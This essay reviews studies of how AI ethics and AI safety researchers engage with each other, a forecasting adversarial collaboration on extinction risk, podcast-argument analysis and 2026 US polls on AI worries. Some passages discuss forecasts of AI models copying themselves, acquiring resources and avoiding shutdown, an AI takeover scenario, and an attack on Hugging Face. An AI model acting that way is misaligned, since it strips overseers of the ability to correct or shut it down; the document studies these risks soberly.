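Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a refusal to engage or a withdrawal from engagement, but the scoring behind their 95.4% figure can't distinguish refusal from irrelevance. A paper on errors in facial recognition, for example, counts as disengaged even though it has no particular reason to discuss superintelligence. The model was also told not to count work on the other field's topics as engagement by itself, so an ethics paper about a safety technique, such as training chatbots on human feedback, gets the lowest engagement score unless it also discusses safety as a field.

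Three-quarters of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never refer to the other field. Of the papers that do, roughly 85% are still disengaged, usually because they mention it only in passing.

The scoring is not very reliable. The two researchers checked 272 papers by hand, including all 172 that the model had first placed in one of the three rare modes. They used Cohen's kappa to measure their agreement with the model, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was modest, at 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. They then read the model's reasons wherever they had disagreed with it, and changed their own scores if they found the reasons persuasive. This raised agreement to 0.68 and 0.62, but it also meant the human scores were no longer independent of the model's.

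The remaining 100 papers they checked were a random sample of the more than 3,300 disengaged ones. If the model misclassified even 1% of that group, it missed more than 30 papers that do engage, about as many as the whole confrontation group contains. The finding that engagement is rare would still hold, but the exact counts might be wrong.

### Why ethics papers confront more often

Ethics papers are more than four times as likely as safety papers to challenge the other field. Some of these ethics papers argue, as capability sceptics do, that fears of losing control assume a level of functioning that deployed systems often lack. Others call the focus on future threats a distraction.

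Part of the difference could come from how Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh built their two collections. For ethics, they took everything published at the field's two largest conferences since 2018, apart from talk and workshop proposals. AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so they combined an earlier literature review with papers from 35 laboratories and other organisations and from a list of individual researchers. The safety collection therefore contains a lot of technical work from places such as Google Research and Meta, and researchers seldom use technical papers to argue with anyone.

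One of them is a paper on self-supervised learning, in which a model learns from unlabelled data. Yann LeCun and David Krueger co-wrote it with others, though they disagree about the risk of human extinction from AI. LeCun thinks fears of extinction are overblown, while Krueger also co-wrote a long survey of unsolved problems in alignment.

But technical papers can't explain the whole asymmetry. If they were only diluting the safety collection, it would also have fewer papers than the ethics collection in the other two rare modes, but it has nearly twice as many. Excluding the disengaged papers, 37% of the ethics papers are confrontational, compared with 7% of the safety papers.

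More plausibly, the two fields argue in different places. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh left out blog posts because they usually lack the information the study needed, but they acknowledge that safety researchers discuss much of their latest work on forums such as LessWrong. Safety researchers would probably publish attacks on AI ethics there too, while ethics researchers can publish attacks on AI safety at recognised conferences. The collection also excludes ethics work in journals, including the one that published Gebru and Émile Torres's TESCREAL paper, so it misses some attacks by ethics researchers as well.

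Six is also a small number, so a few more hostile safety papers would change the ratio a lot. Still, the difference is too large for chance alone to explain.

Even the papers that take on the other field rarely reject particular worries. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had a language model record the positions that the 163 papers in the three rare modes took on specific risks and remedies. Of the 1,254 positions, 71% were endorsements, 26% were conditional endorsements, and only 1.4% disputed a risk or remedy outright. They did not check this round of coding against an independent human reading, so the percentages are rough.

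### Shared problems and the argument over values

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh identify seven kinds of risk that both fields study: opaque systems, badly specified requirements, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance, undisclosed training data, malicious use, and systems that fail when conditions differ from those in training. The fields mostly ask different questions about these risks. For example, when an opaque system turns someone down, ethics researchers tend to ask whether that person gets an explanation they can act on, while safety researchers try to understand what the model is computing so that they can monitor or control it. Ethics researchers also ask whether a system stays fair when conditions change, while safety researchers ask whether it still works.

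They also found that some worries appear almost entirely in one field or the other. Ethics papers discuss racial disparity, surveillance through facial recognition, and the treatment of the crowdworkers who label data. Safety papers discuss catastrophic risk, AI systems that improve themselves, and collusion between agents.

The two fields engage with each other most directly on value alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act on human values, but they also clash over it. About 10% of disengaged papers deal with moral reasoning as a way of reducing harm, compared with 31% of bridging papers and 31% of confrontational ones. The pattern is similar for reward modelling, in which developers train one model to predict which answers people will prefer and use its predictions to train another. Around 10% of disengaged papers address it, compared with 25% of bridging papers and 38% of confrontational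 ones.

An example shows why the same technique attracts both bridging and confrontational papers. Suppose 60 out of 100 people prefer a blunt answer to a question about religion, and 40 prefer a cautious one. A simple reward model gives each answer one score, so the chatbot learns to be blunt with everybody. A bridging paper might accept the technique and propose a version that serves both groups. A confrontational paper might argue that nobody should combine contested values into a single target at all, and question who chose the 100 people.

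A better reward model wouldn't settle that, because the disagreement is partly about who should decide. This is a technical version of the industry critics' complaint about concentrated power. Safety researchers have their own reason to care who decides, since a system that reliably follows the wrong people's values could also be dangerous.

The two fields don't engage with each other in this way on engineering problems. None of the 59 bridging or 32 confrontational papers deal with making models robust against attack, although a fifth of the disengaged papers do. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh think researchers should study how the two fields' safeguards interfere with each other. They cite evidence that methods for reducing toxic speech have made language models more biased against marginalised groups.

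They also found that only six papers across the three rare modes discuss whether many AI systems can be dangerous together when each seems safe alone. After the coordinated attack on Hugging Face, that looks like a serious gap.

Oversight of companies is, in principle, an easier subject to cooperate on. Of the 38 safety papers that bridge the fields, 13 discuss subjects such as independent audits and incident reporting. So do seven of the 26 confrontational ethics papers, but only one of the 21 bridging ethics papers. Some ethics researchers who reject the safety field's framing are therefore working on forms of oversight that many safety researchers also want.

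### What researchers say when someone asks them

For *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 experts in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. They mainly studied research on human participants, such as interviews and experiments, and why there is so little of it. They also asked the experts how often they collaborate and how serious they think various risks are.

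They sorted people by discipline, placing those who worked on alignment and interpretability in the technical group and those who did empirical research on ethics and fairness in the "sociotechnical" group. Technical researchers reported collaborating across disciplines significantly less than sociotechnical or governance researchers, and they gave less credit to studies of human participants. However, 77 of the 93 respondents said they worked in more than one area, which fits Roytburg and Miller's large group of mixed authors better than their description of a schism.

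The interviewees mostly blamed distance and practical obstacles. One philosopher said that "the methods are different, but the mental structure is the same", and that it was hard to find the right experts in human-centred AI. Money was also an obstacle. One researcher put the cost of a computational paper at under $1,000, while another had to abandon a planned $300,000 study of how people interact with AI after losing a grant. Some students said their supervisors discouraged research on people. One planned to "shoehorn in" the topics they cared about while making their doctorate look like ordinary AI research.

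There was also some resentment. A governance researcher observed that at a conference meant to unite the fields, "the safety groups have money and presence". This imbalance may also help explain why more of the confrontation comes from ethics papers, since people usually have more reason to criticise a better-funded group than a poorer one.

Bo and colleagues asked all participants to rate four risks: programmers losing their skills; smaller languages disappearing; biased decisions in courts, hospitals and hiring; and human extinction. The experts rated biased decisions and extinction higher than the other two, though they thought biased decisions were far more likely to be happening already. The most surprising result is that experts from different disciplines did not differ significantly in how serious they thought the risks were. If ethics researchers generally regarded extinction as a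 fantasy, or safety researchers regarded bias as trivial, their ratings should have differed.

However, the groups were small (32 technical researchers, 26 sociotechnical, 25 in governance and 10 in philosophy and related work), so the survey could easily have missed a moderate difference. Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through the annual conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which exists partly to bring the fields together, so anyone who despises the other field would probably have stayed away. The questionnaire also had no questions about what respondents thought of one another.

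### What silence means

Open disagreement is rare in scientific papers on any subject. In *Investigating disagreement in the scientific literature*, Lamers, Boyack and colleagues (2021) searched sentences citing other work in about four million articles published between 2000 and 2015 for phrases such as "no consensus" or "controversy". They found signs of disagreement in 0.31% of those sentences. The rate was 0.61% in the social sciences and humanities and 0.06% in mathematics and computer science.

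The two sets of percentages aren't directly comparable. Lamers and colleagues counted sentences, while Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classified whole papers. Lamers and colleagues also missed a lot of disagreement because they chose their phrases to avoid false alarms. Still, the articles they studied averaged about 30 citing sentences each. If that average holds for computer science, fewer than 2% of its papers would contain even one sentence that Lamers and colleagues would flag. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh count a paper as confrontational only if the dispute is a major thread in it, so 32 such papers may be quite a lot by the standards of computer science.

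The small number of confrontational papers is poor evidence that AI ethics and AI safety researchers get on well. Reviewers and editors discourage personal attacks, and researchers who dislike each other can say so in essays and posts, where sceptics have accused safety advocates of doing AI companies' marketing. The large number of papers that don't engage with the other field is equally poor evidence of hostility, because most researchers in any field ignore most other fields and seldom write papers with people in other departments.

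A paper's silence about the other field is more significant when the paper has an obvious reason to mention it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh made a list of topics for each field and checked which ones every paper addressed. Even among disengaged papers, 17% of the topics in ethics papers came from the safety list, and 28% of those in safety papers came from the ethics list. These papers addressed the other field's problems without discussing that field's views on them. This is a failure to engage, and it can lead researchers to rediscover published results. Contempt could explain it, but so could the obstacles that Bo and colleagues' interviewees described, such as not knowing whom to ask.

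## What happens when worried experts and sceptics argue their case in detail

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how well people predict events, paid 22 people who disagreed about AI, half of them "concerned" and half "sceptical", to argue with one another for eight weeks. In this method, called adversarial collaboration, opponents describe each other's views fairly and then look for evidence that would change somebody's mind. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues reported the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The journal Risk Analysis later published their article about the project, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates: Exploring the limits of adversarial collaboration* (2025).

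These sceptics expected AI to become very capable but doubted that it would cause extinction. Their median forecast was a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, close to the concerned group's median of 88%. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and the other two were experts in their fields. The institute recruited all 11 from a tournament it had run in 2022, where each had put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 below 1%. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. Nobody chose participants for their views on labour, art or bias, so the results reveal little about critics of the AI industry.

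### Eight weeks of argument

The sceptics began by reading a series of essays on AI risk by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy. Both groups then debated on a private forum. Every two weeks each participant also had a video call with an opponent, in which they had to summarise each other's positions and look for "cruxes", events before 2030 that would shift their estimates. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas. The organisers turned 33 of these into questions to answer in about ten minutes each, and wrote four more that took about an hour. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

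Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues defined such a catastrophe narrowly, as human extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, the population stayed below one million or the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year.

| | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
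| **Concerned** | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |
| **Sceptical** | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |

Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six attributed this to how politicians and the public were responding to AI after the release of GPT-4, just before the project began. The fourth had thought harder about how often other species survived the arrival of humans. The fifth moved some probability to an AI takeover that leaves people alive, which the definition excludes, and the sixth gave no reason. So the discussion itself changed at most three of the six estimates. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered them.

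Academics who have taken part in other adversarial collaborations report more change in their beliefs. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% described some change, 24% described none, and 41% gave more complicated answers. However, some of those academics had run studies together and so had new results to respond to, while the 22 forecasters had only each other's arguments.

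The two groups did at least understand each other's arguments. At the end, participants listed the three best points on each side, and the two groups' lists largely matched. Both groups knew that the sceptics thought many separate things would have to go wrong, that killing everyone would be hard, and that the case for danger was mostly theoretical. They also knew that the concerned group thought nobody could yet control such systems and that competition would make companies careless. The institute's own staff judged how well the lists matched, and some participants still complained of being misunderstood. But the result counts against a suspicion common on both sides, that the others would change their minds if they heard the case properly.

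### What would change their minds

The question that did most to bring individual sceptics and concerned participants closer together was whether, by the end of 2030, METR or a similar organisation would conclude that the best AI models could work out how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down "in the wild". The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance and the median concerned participant 25%.

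Rosenberg and colleagues work through the effect on a sceptic and a concerned participant to whom they gave the names Blake and Yael.

| | Blake (sceptical) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chance of catastrophe, original estimate** | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| **Chance of catastrophe if METR finds these abilities** | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| **Chance of catastrophe if it doesn't** | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |
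| **Chance that METR finds them** | 15% | 31.5% | |

If METR finds the abilities, the gap between Blake and Yael will widen, because Yael will become much more worried and Blake will barely react. If METR doesn't find them, the gap will narrow. To weigh these outcomes, Rosenberg and colleagues combined the two forecasts in the bottom row into a single probability of about 22.2% that METR finds the abilities. The expected gap is then 0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points, one point narrower than at the start. On the logarithmic scale they prefer, the reduction is 5.35%.

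The gap narrows by even that one point only because the combined probability, which includes Blake's forecast, makes reassuring news more likely than Yael thinks it is. Weighted by Yael's own probability of 31.5%, Yael's two possible estimates average 22.9%, the same as Yael's starting estimate. They have to, because anyone who expects to be less worried later should be less worried now.

A question matters more to people who disagree about its answer. Flint, a sceptic, gave a 1% chance that METR would find these abilities, while Riley, who was concerned, gave 55%. Learning whether METR found them would remove about 23% of their disagreement.

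The attack on Hugging Face, which METR investigated, came uncomfortably close to what the question describes, but the question also covers copying and resisting shutdown. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary on LessWrong pointed out that "avoiding being deactivated" could mean renting servers from several companies so that one copy replaces another, or breaking into secure private computing clusters, which is far harder. So in 2030 the two sides could agree about everything that had happened and still disagree about how to answer the question.

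Both groups said they would learn a lot if people like themselves changed their minds. If at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates by 2030, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop from 25% to 6%. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered that question would not change their estimates at all. The most informative question for the sceptics was whether the median superforecaster would come to put the risk of extinction at 5% or more. If that happened, the median sceptic's estimate would rise to 1%. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants probably assumed that people whose reasoning they trust would have a good reason for changing their minds, and doubt that this is simple deference.

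Several popular topics turned out to matter very little. The median person in each group would not change their estimate of extinction risk if American economic growth sped up, if AI wrote apps and academic articles entirely by itself, or if a law required tests before release. The sceptics gave a 20% chance that AI would solve novel mathematical problems by 2030, and the concerned group gave only 10%. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 looks like a yes to that question. Yet the median sceptic's estimate of extinction risk would be 0.12% after a yes and 0.10% after a no, and the concerned group's would be slightly lower after a yes. So a result that proves sceptics wrong about AI's capabilities may barely change the views of people who are sceptical about extinction risk.

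All these conditional forecasts are shaky. In one of the ten-minute questions, the concerned group considered two events in which AI kills large and growing numbers of people by 2030. The median participant said this would put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 37%. When they spent about an hour on the same question, the median was 17%, which is lower than their estimate without such a disaster. Individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. Some concerned participants had also expected new policies to make little difference to their estimates, but lowered those estimates during the project because politicians were paying attention.

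### Agreement over a thousand years

The two groups were much closer when Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a longer period and a wider set of disasters, which included extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in average human well-being to below four out of ten. These disasters could result from misuse of AI, accidents or AI pursuing the wrong goals.

| When one of these happens | Concerned median | Sceptical median |
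|---|---|---|
| **Before 2100** | 35% | 7.6% |
| **2100 to 2200** | 3% | 12% |
| **2200 to 3023** | 1% | 20% |
| **At any time in the thousand years** | 40% | 30% |

(The rows do not add up because each is the median of a separate set of answers.)

The concerned group thinks the danger will come this century or probably not at all, while the sceptics think it is spread over the whole millennium. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. Three of the 11 sceptics answered "never".

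When asked what would happen in the centuries in between, sceptics said that a long tail of important tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind software, and that society might decide not to use the most powerful systems. They gave a 20% chance that by 2100 people would have built powerful AI but not deployed it widely, compared with 4% from the concerned group.

Nobody has shown that people can forecast even seventy years ahead, let alone a thousand. Most of the evidence on forecasting skill comes from political questions that resolve within two years. It is better to read the figures as a record of attitudes, and these sceptics' attitudes were far from complacent. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Another saw no reason for governments to respond differently to a 1% chance and a 25% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity. But the dates matter for policy,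 because someone who expects four centuries of warning has little reason to support an emergency halt.

The narrow definition of catastrophe explains only part of the disagreement. A LessWrong reader thought some other extremely bad outcome was perhaps five times as likely as extinction, and found the focus on extinction misleading. Rosenberg and colleagues also asked how likely AI was to kill more than 60% of people within a five-year period before 2100. The median answer was 32% among the worried experts and 1% among the sceptics, which is closer than under the narrower definition but still far apart.

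Rosenberg and colleagues suspect that much of the remaining disagreement has little to do with AI. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and that long chains of reasoning about the future usually fail at some step. The concerned participants pointed out that the arrival of humans, a more intelligent species, has often been fatal for other species. Each group thought the other was making the extraordinary claim. Sceptics thought many things would all have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while the concerned participants thought many things would all have to go right for it to survive.

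### How earlier forecasts turned out

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares 38 forecasts from the 2022 tournament with what happened by mid-2025. Four of them concerned AI. Three were about scores on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and the fourth was about when an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

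AI beat expectations on all four. On average, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes a 9.7% probability and the experts 24.6%. The forecasts were furthest off on the olympiad. Superforecasters had expected AI to win a gold medal in 2035 and experts in 2030, but AI systems did so in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that result a 2.3% probability and experts 8.6%.

Both groups underestimated how fast AI would progress, the superforecasters by more. This is evidence against the sceptics' assumption that change is gradual, at least for AI. Some of them had argued that 2100 was too soon for a machine capable of killing everyone, and that argument is weaker if AI capabilities are arriving years earlier than forecast. The result on a mathematics test doesn't affect their other arguments, that an AI may never want to kill everyone and would find it hard to do so.

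The experts' advantage on AI did not extend to climate technology, where both groups overestimated progress and the experts were further off. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, the superforecasters expected $4.50, and the real price was $7.50. The climate experts were not the same people as the AI experts, but perhaps specialists in general expect fast progress in their own field, and the AI experts did better because AI did progress quickly.

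Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. The institute found no relationship between people's short-run accuracy and how much long-term risk they saw, so neither side can yet claim that the better forecasters agree with it. The check covers all 169 participants in the 2022 tournament, not the 22 people who argued the following spring. Only four questions were about AI, and three of those were about test scores that tend to rise together, so they provide limited evidence.

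### What podcast guests disagree about

Adversarial collaboration is slow and needs willing opponents. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, tried to find the sources of disagreement without bringing anyone together. They used language models to extract conclusions about AI, and the premises supporting them, from what guests had said on the Lex Fridman Podcast, an interview show, between April 2018 and March 2026. This produced 1,943 conclusions, each usually supported by about five premises. The researchers sorted the premises into five kinds.

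- Definitions, such as the claim by Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks advanced AI is uncontrollable, that controlling it for ever would amount to a "perpetual safety machine".
- Facts about the present or past, such as Yann LeCun's point that people have always developed countermeasures to new technologies.
- Forecasts, such as LeCun's expectation that everyone will have an AI assistant at least as clever as any AI trying to manipulate them.
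- Causal claims, such as his belief that this assistant will block manipulation as a spam filter blocks junk mail.
- Evaluations, such as the neuroscientist Andrew Huberman's preference for human company over artificial company.

LeCun and Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable, and they largely agree about what AI can do today. Koçak and colleagues trace their disagreement to three questions: whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, whether many well-behaved AI systems could contain the damage done by a bad one, and whether the history of countermeasures applies to a disaster that leaves no second chance. Four smaller disagreements would disappear if the two men settled the first question.

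Koçak and colleagues then compared every optimistic argument with every pessimistic one on three topics, except when both arguments came from the same speaker. The table gives the share of basic disagreements, meaning those that would remain even if another disagreement were settled.

| Basic disagreements about | Extinction | Jobs | AI companionship |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Causes** | 40.1% | 37.8% | 42.3% |
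| **Forecasts** | 25.7% | 47.8% | 10.7% |
| **Facts** | 19.0% | 7.5% | 6.9% |
| **Values** | 11.1% | 6.7% | 33.4% (of all disagreements, basic or not) |

On extinction and jobs, the speakers mostly disagree about what AI will do and why. They often cite facts but disagree about them much less. On extinction, factual claims made up 38.6% of the premises but half that share of the basic disagreements.

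Values matter more in arguments about companionship, though causes are still the largest source of disagreement. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the chatbot company Replika, says that talking to an AI can make people less lonely. Huberman doesn't dispute that, but he doubts that comfort from a machine is what lonely people are missing. Values come up in 33.4% of disagreements, compared with the 25.6% that Koçak and colleagues would expect from how often speakers appeal to values. With only 65 conclusions to compare, that difference could be due to chance.

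Averages also hide some disputes about values. Sam Altman and the investor Ray Dalio agree that AI will eliminate jobs, but they disagree on the causal questions of whether the gains will spread and whether displaced workers will recover without help. They also disagree on two questions of value that better employment figures would not settle: whether the change is worth the harm to social stability, and whether a change that helps people on average calls for urgent action on behalf of those it hurts.

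Koçak and colleagues conclude that arguments about AI risk are not mainly moral, and cite the 2023 adversarial collaboration in support. That seems right for the people they studied, but both studies drew heavily on people who already thought about AI in terms of forecasts and mechanisms, so they probably captured little of the dispute between AI ethics and AI safety researchers over whose values a system should follow. Speakers also left 42.5% of their value judgements unstated, so the language models had to infer them. Two people checked the extracted arguments for a sample of thirty speakers.

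The five categories also leave out disagreement about what kind of argument deserves belief. Rosenberg and colleagues found this kind of disagreement, with one side trusting theory and the other waiting for examples. It would probably be classified as a dispute about forecasts or causes, which Koçak and colleagues hope research can narrow. But research will do so more slowly if the parties can't agree on what counts as evidence.

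The podcast's optimists include both LeCun, who thinks poorly of language models, and Altman, whose company sells them, so they are not the same group as AI's sceptics. An industry critic who thinks that AI is overrated and that it is ruining translators' livelihoods would count as a pessimist about jobs, alongside safety advocates who expect AI to do everything.

### Common ground between forecasters and sceptics

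Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, who are sceptical of extinction risk, have argued publicly with safety advocates. In April 2025 they published *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay predicting that AI will change the economy gradually, as earlier inventions did. The same month, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published *AI 2027*, a forecast in which AI begins to automate AI research and then improves very fast. In November 2025 members of both teams wrote a joint statement for Asterisk magazine, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

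The teams still held very different views of the next decade, which Kokotajlo's side thought might bring superintelligence and swarms of satellites collecting the sun's energy. But according to a summary of the statement on a bibliography page for Kapoor, both teams agreed that AI would have an economic impact comparable to the internet's while continuing to fail at routine tasks until at least 2029. They also agreed that nobody has solved alignment, so training a model to behave well is not enough to make it safe. They wanted governments to keep AI from controlling critical systems on its own or improving itself unmonitored, to require openness and independent audits from developers, and to get better at tracking what the companies are doing. They also supported the spread of useful AI through the economy.

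The last of those restrictions concerns their deepest disagreement. In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Kokotajlo's side expects AI to enter a self-improvement loop within two to ten years, and thinks this would make the other side's arguments about what AI can't do irrelevant. Narayanan and Kapoor have explained in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, why a middle ground is hard to find. They can still support watching for such a loop, because monitoring does little harm if the loop never starts. Amodei's report that AI is speeding up its own development strengthens the case for monitoring, although faster research is still some way from the runaway loop that *AI 2027* describes.

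## What opinion polls show about the public's worries

Most Americans worry about AI, and their worries include most of what safety advocates and sceptics warn about. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five national surveys for the website Our World in Data. In all five, more people viewed AI negatively than positively.

Roser used only surveys that recruit people at random. He left out opt-in panels, which anyone can join, because they can produce absurd results. In one opt-in poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, but when Pew Research Center asked a random sample the same question, 3% did. The YouGov, CBS News and Rutgers University polls described below all use opt-in panels, so their figures are less reliable than those from Pew, Gallup or AP-NORC.

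Pew's survey, the best known of Roser's five, covered 3,488 adults between 22 and 28 June 2026. Pew asked how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" made them feel, and 52% said they were more concerned than excited. Only 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% felt both equally.

*Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) shows that concern about AI jumped from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, as ChatGPT spread, and has stayed within two points of that since. But between 2023 and 2026, concern rose from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 and fell from 59% to 47% among people aged 50 to 64.

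### How a middle answer changes the result

Pew found more than five worried people for each excited one, but that ratio depends partly on the answers people could choose from. Gallup and Quinnipiac University both asked people to weigh AI's harm against its good, but only Gallup offered a middle answer.

| Pollster | Dates in 2026 | Adults | Middle answer? | Negative | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
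| **Pew** | 22–28 June | 3,488 | Yes | 52% | 9% |
| **Gallup** | 4–11 May | 3,270 | Yes | Nearly 40% | 9% |
| **Quinnipiac** | 19–23 March | 1,397 | No | 55% | 34% |

When a poll offers no middle answer, the positive share is almost four times as large, while the negative share grows by less than half. People with mild hopes for AI seem to choose the middle answer more readily than people with mild fears. The comparison is imperfect because Quinnipiac telephoned people and Gallup surveyed them online two months later. A politician who reads only Pew's 9% will think that almost nobody is positive about AI, but Quinnipiac's 34% suggests that quite a lot of people are mildly positive.

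Roser's title also goes slightly too far, because at least one way of asking does not produce a negative majority. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, found that 42% of voters expected AI to be more helpful in future and 39% more harmful. That is close to a tie, and the poll covers only voters.

Polls get steadier answers when they ask about the speed of AI development. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a joint venture of the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago. Between 24 and 28 September, 64% said AI technology in the United States was developing too fast, 8% said too slowly, and about a quarter thought the pace was right.

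Seven months earlier, the figure was 63% in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). Between the two polls came the attack on Hugging Face, Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown. Pew also counted 16% who were not sure, some of whom would presumably have said "too fast" if pressed. Most people who might have been alarmed by the summer's events were already alarmed, and the polls show no sign that those events made many more Americans want AI to slow down.

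Polls are less clear about what people want done about the speed of AI development. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, found that Americans want to slow AI's development but not stop it. The same week, Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) described a Politico poll of more than 2,000 adults in which 48% agreed that AI is now advanced enough that development should pause outright. The middle answer probably explains this apparent contradiction too. Slowing down falls between stopping and carrying on, and people who would choose it must pick another answer when a pollster leaves it out.

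### How many people fear extinction

In the same Politico poll, about two-thirds of Americans saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity. 17% were "almost certain" that it could, and 22% said the risk was very small or nonexistent. Only 26% thought that AI leaders who warn of extinction were doing it as a marketing stunt. Sceptics make this charge against the warnings more often than any other, but it was a minority view among the public, at least in the week when Coxon's posts and Amodei's essay were in the news.

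Quinnipiac asked in September, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Roser reports that 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. He adds the two figures and concludes that 73% of Americans believe there is such a risk.

That reading is generous, because "could potentially" is a very weak claim, and a person can be somewhat concerned about something they think very unlikely. "Moderate" is also vague. One of the sceptical forecasters in the 2023 adversarial collaboration wrote that a 1% risk is a high risk, and might well have told Politico that the chance was moderate. Someone else could mean 40%. A poll like this can show that most people no longer find the idea ridiculous, which would have surprised people who followed the subject in 2021, but it can't show how likely they think it is.

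If the 17% who are almost certain meant what they said, about a sixth of the country is more pessimistic than the safety researchers. In that collaboration, the most pessimistic of the concerned participants ended with an estimate of 55% by 2100. It seems more likely that some of the 17% were expressing general dread. Others may have read "could" as asking whether it was possible, not how likely it was.

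### Which worries come first

Jobs are the public's top worry, though not by much. In Pew's June survey, 71% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024, and 5% expected more. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* also found a rise in the share expecting fewer jobs. According to Semafor, nearly eight in ten of Gallup's respondents expect fewer jobs within a decade, and 6% expect more. Outside the United States, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) found pessimism about jobs and inequality in a survey of 37 countries.

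People are less worried about their own jobs than about jobs in general. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey that Konduparty described in June, 53% worried that AI could put them or someone in their household out of work, and 37% did not. Worry is also more common among people with lower incomes. In a YouGov (2026) poll on 9–11 May, 56% of Americans with family incomes below $50,000 were worried about AI replacing jobs they rely on, compared with 47% of those with higher incomes.

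Loss of control worries the public almost as much as jobs do. In the AP-NORC poll reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), about eight in ten respondents said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said so of protecting workers. Majorities said the same about limiting environmental harm and growing the economy. About half said so of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China, which is President Trump's stated reason for not slowing down.

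The near-tie comes from letting people rate each worry separately, so they don't have to choose between them. When the Foundation for American Innovation made voters choose between AI disrupting the economy and AI falling out of human control, they leaned towards economic disruption as the bigger worry.

Worry about quality is harder to rank, because the polls measure it one service at a time. In *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026), 60% were uncomfortable with AI doing healthcare tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, and 30% were comfortable. About half thought it would damage the relationship between patients and doctors. But people were split on whether it would make patients healthier, and of the tasks Pew listed, they were most willing to let AI translate for patients. In Quinnipiac University (2026), 64% expected AI to do more harm than good in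 education, up from 54% a year earlier. These majorities are smaller than those for jobs or control, so quality probably ranks third. None of these figures covers worry about the large amount of low-quality text and images that AI produces.

Many people seem to object more to AI making the final decision than to AI giving bad answers. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports a survey of 5,154 adults between 5 July and 1 August. Fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision, unsupervised, on hiring, loans, college admission, parole or priority for a medical procedure. Yet 34% would let it help with hiring. A capability sceptic could read these results as doubt about AI's accuracy, and a safety advocate could read them as a wish to keep humans in charge, though the respondents may not have distinguished between the two.

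In the Rutgers survey, people who use AI every day were almost as likely to say they were worried about it (48%) as respondents overall (50%). The share of Americans who say AI makes them angry rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30%.

### Whether the same people fear catastrophe and job losses

The published summaries of these polls don't show how many of the people who fear extinction also worry about jobs or other present harms, though someone could probably work this out from the pollsters' raw data. Simple arithmetic and some indirect evidence give a partial answer.

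Quinnipiac found that 73% of people were concerned about human survival, and Pew found that 71% expected fewer jobs. Even if everyone in the 27% without the first worry held the second, 44% of the population (71 minus 27) would still hold both. The polls used different samples in different months, so the sum is rough, but it means that something like half the country or more holds both views. In the AP-NORC poll, where the same people answered both questions, at least 60% must have called both human control and workers' protection highly important.

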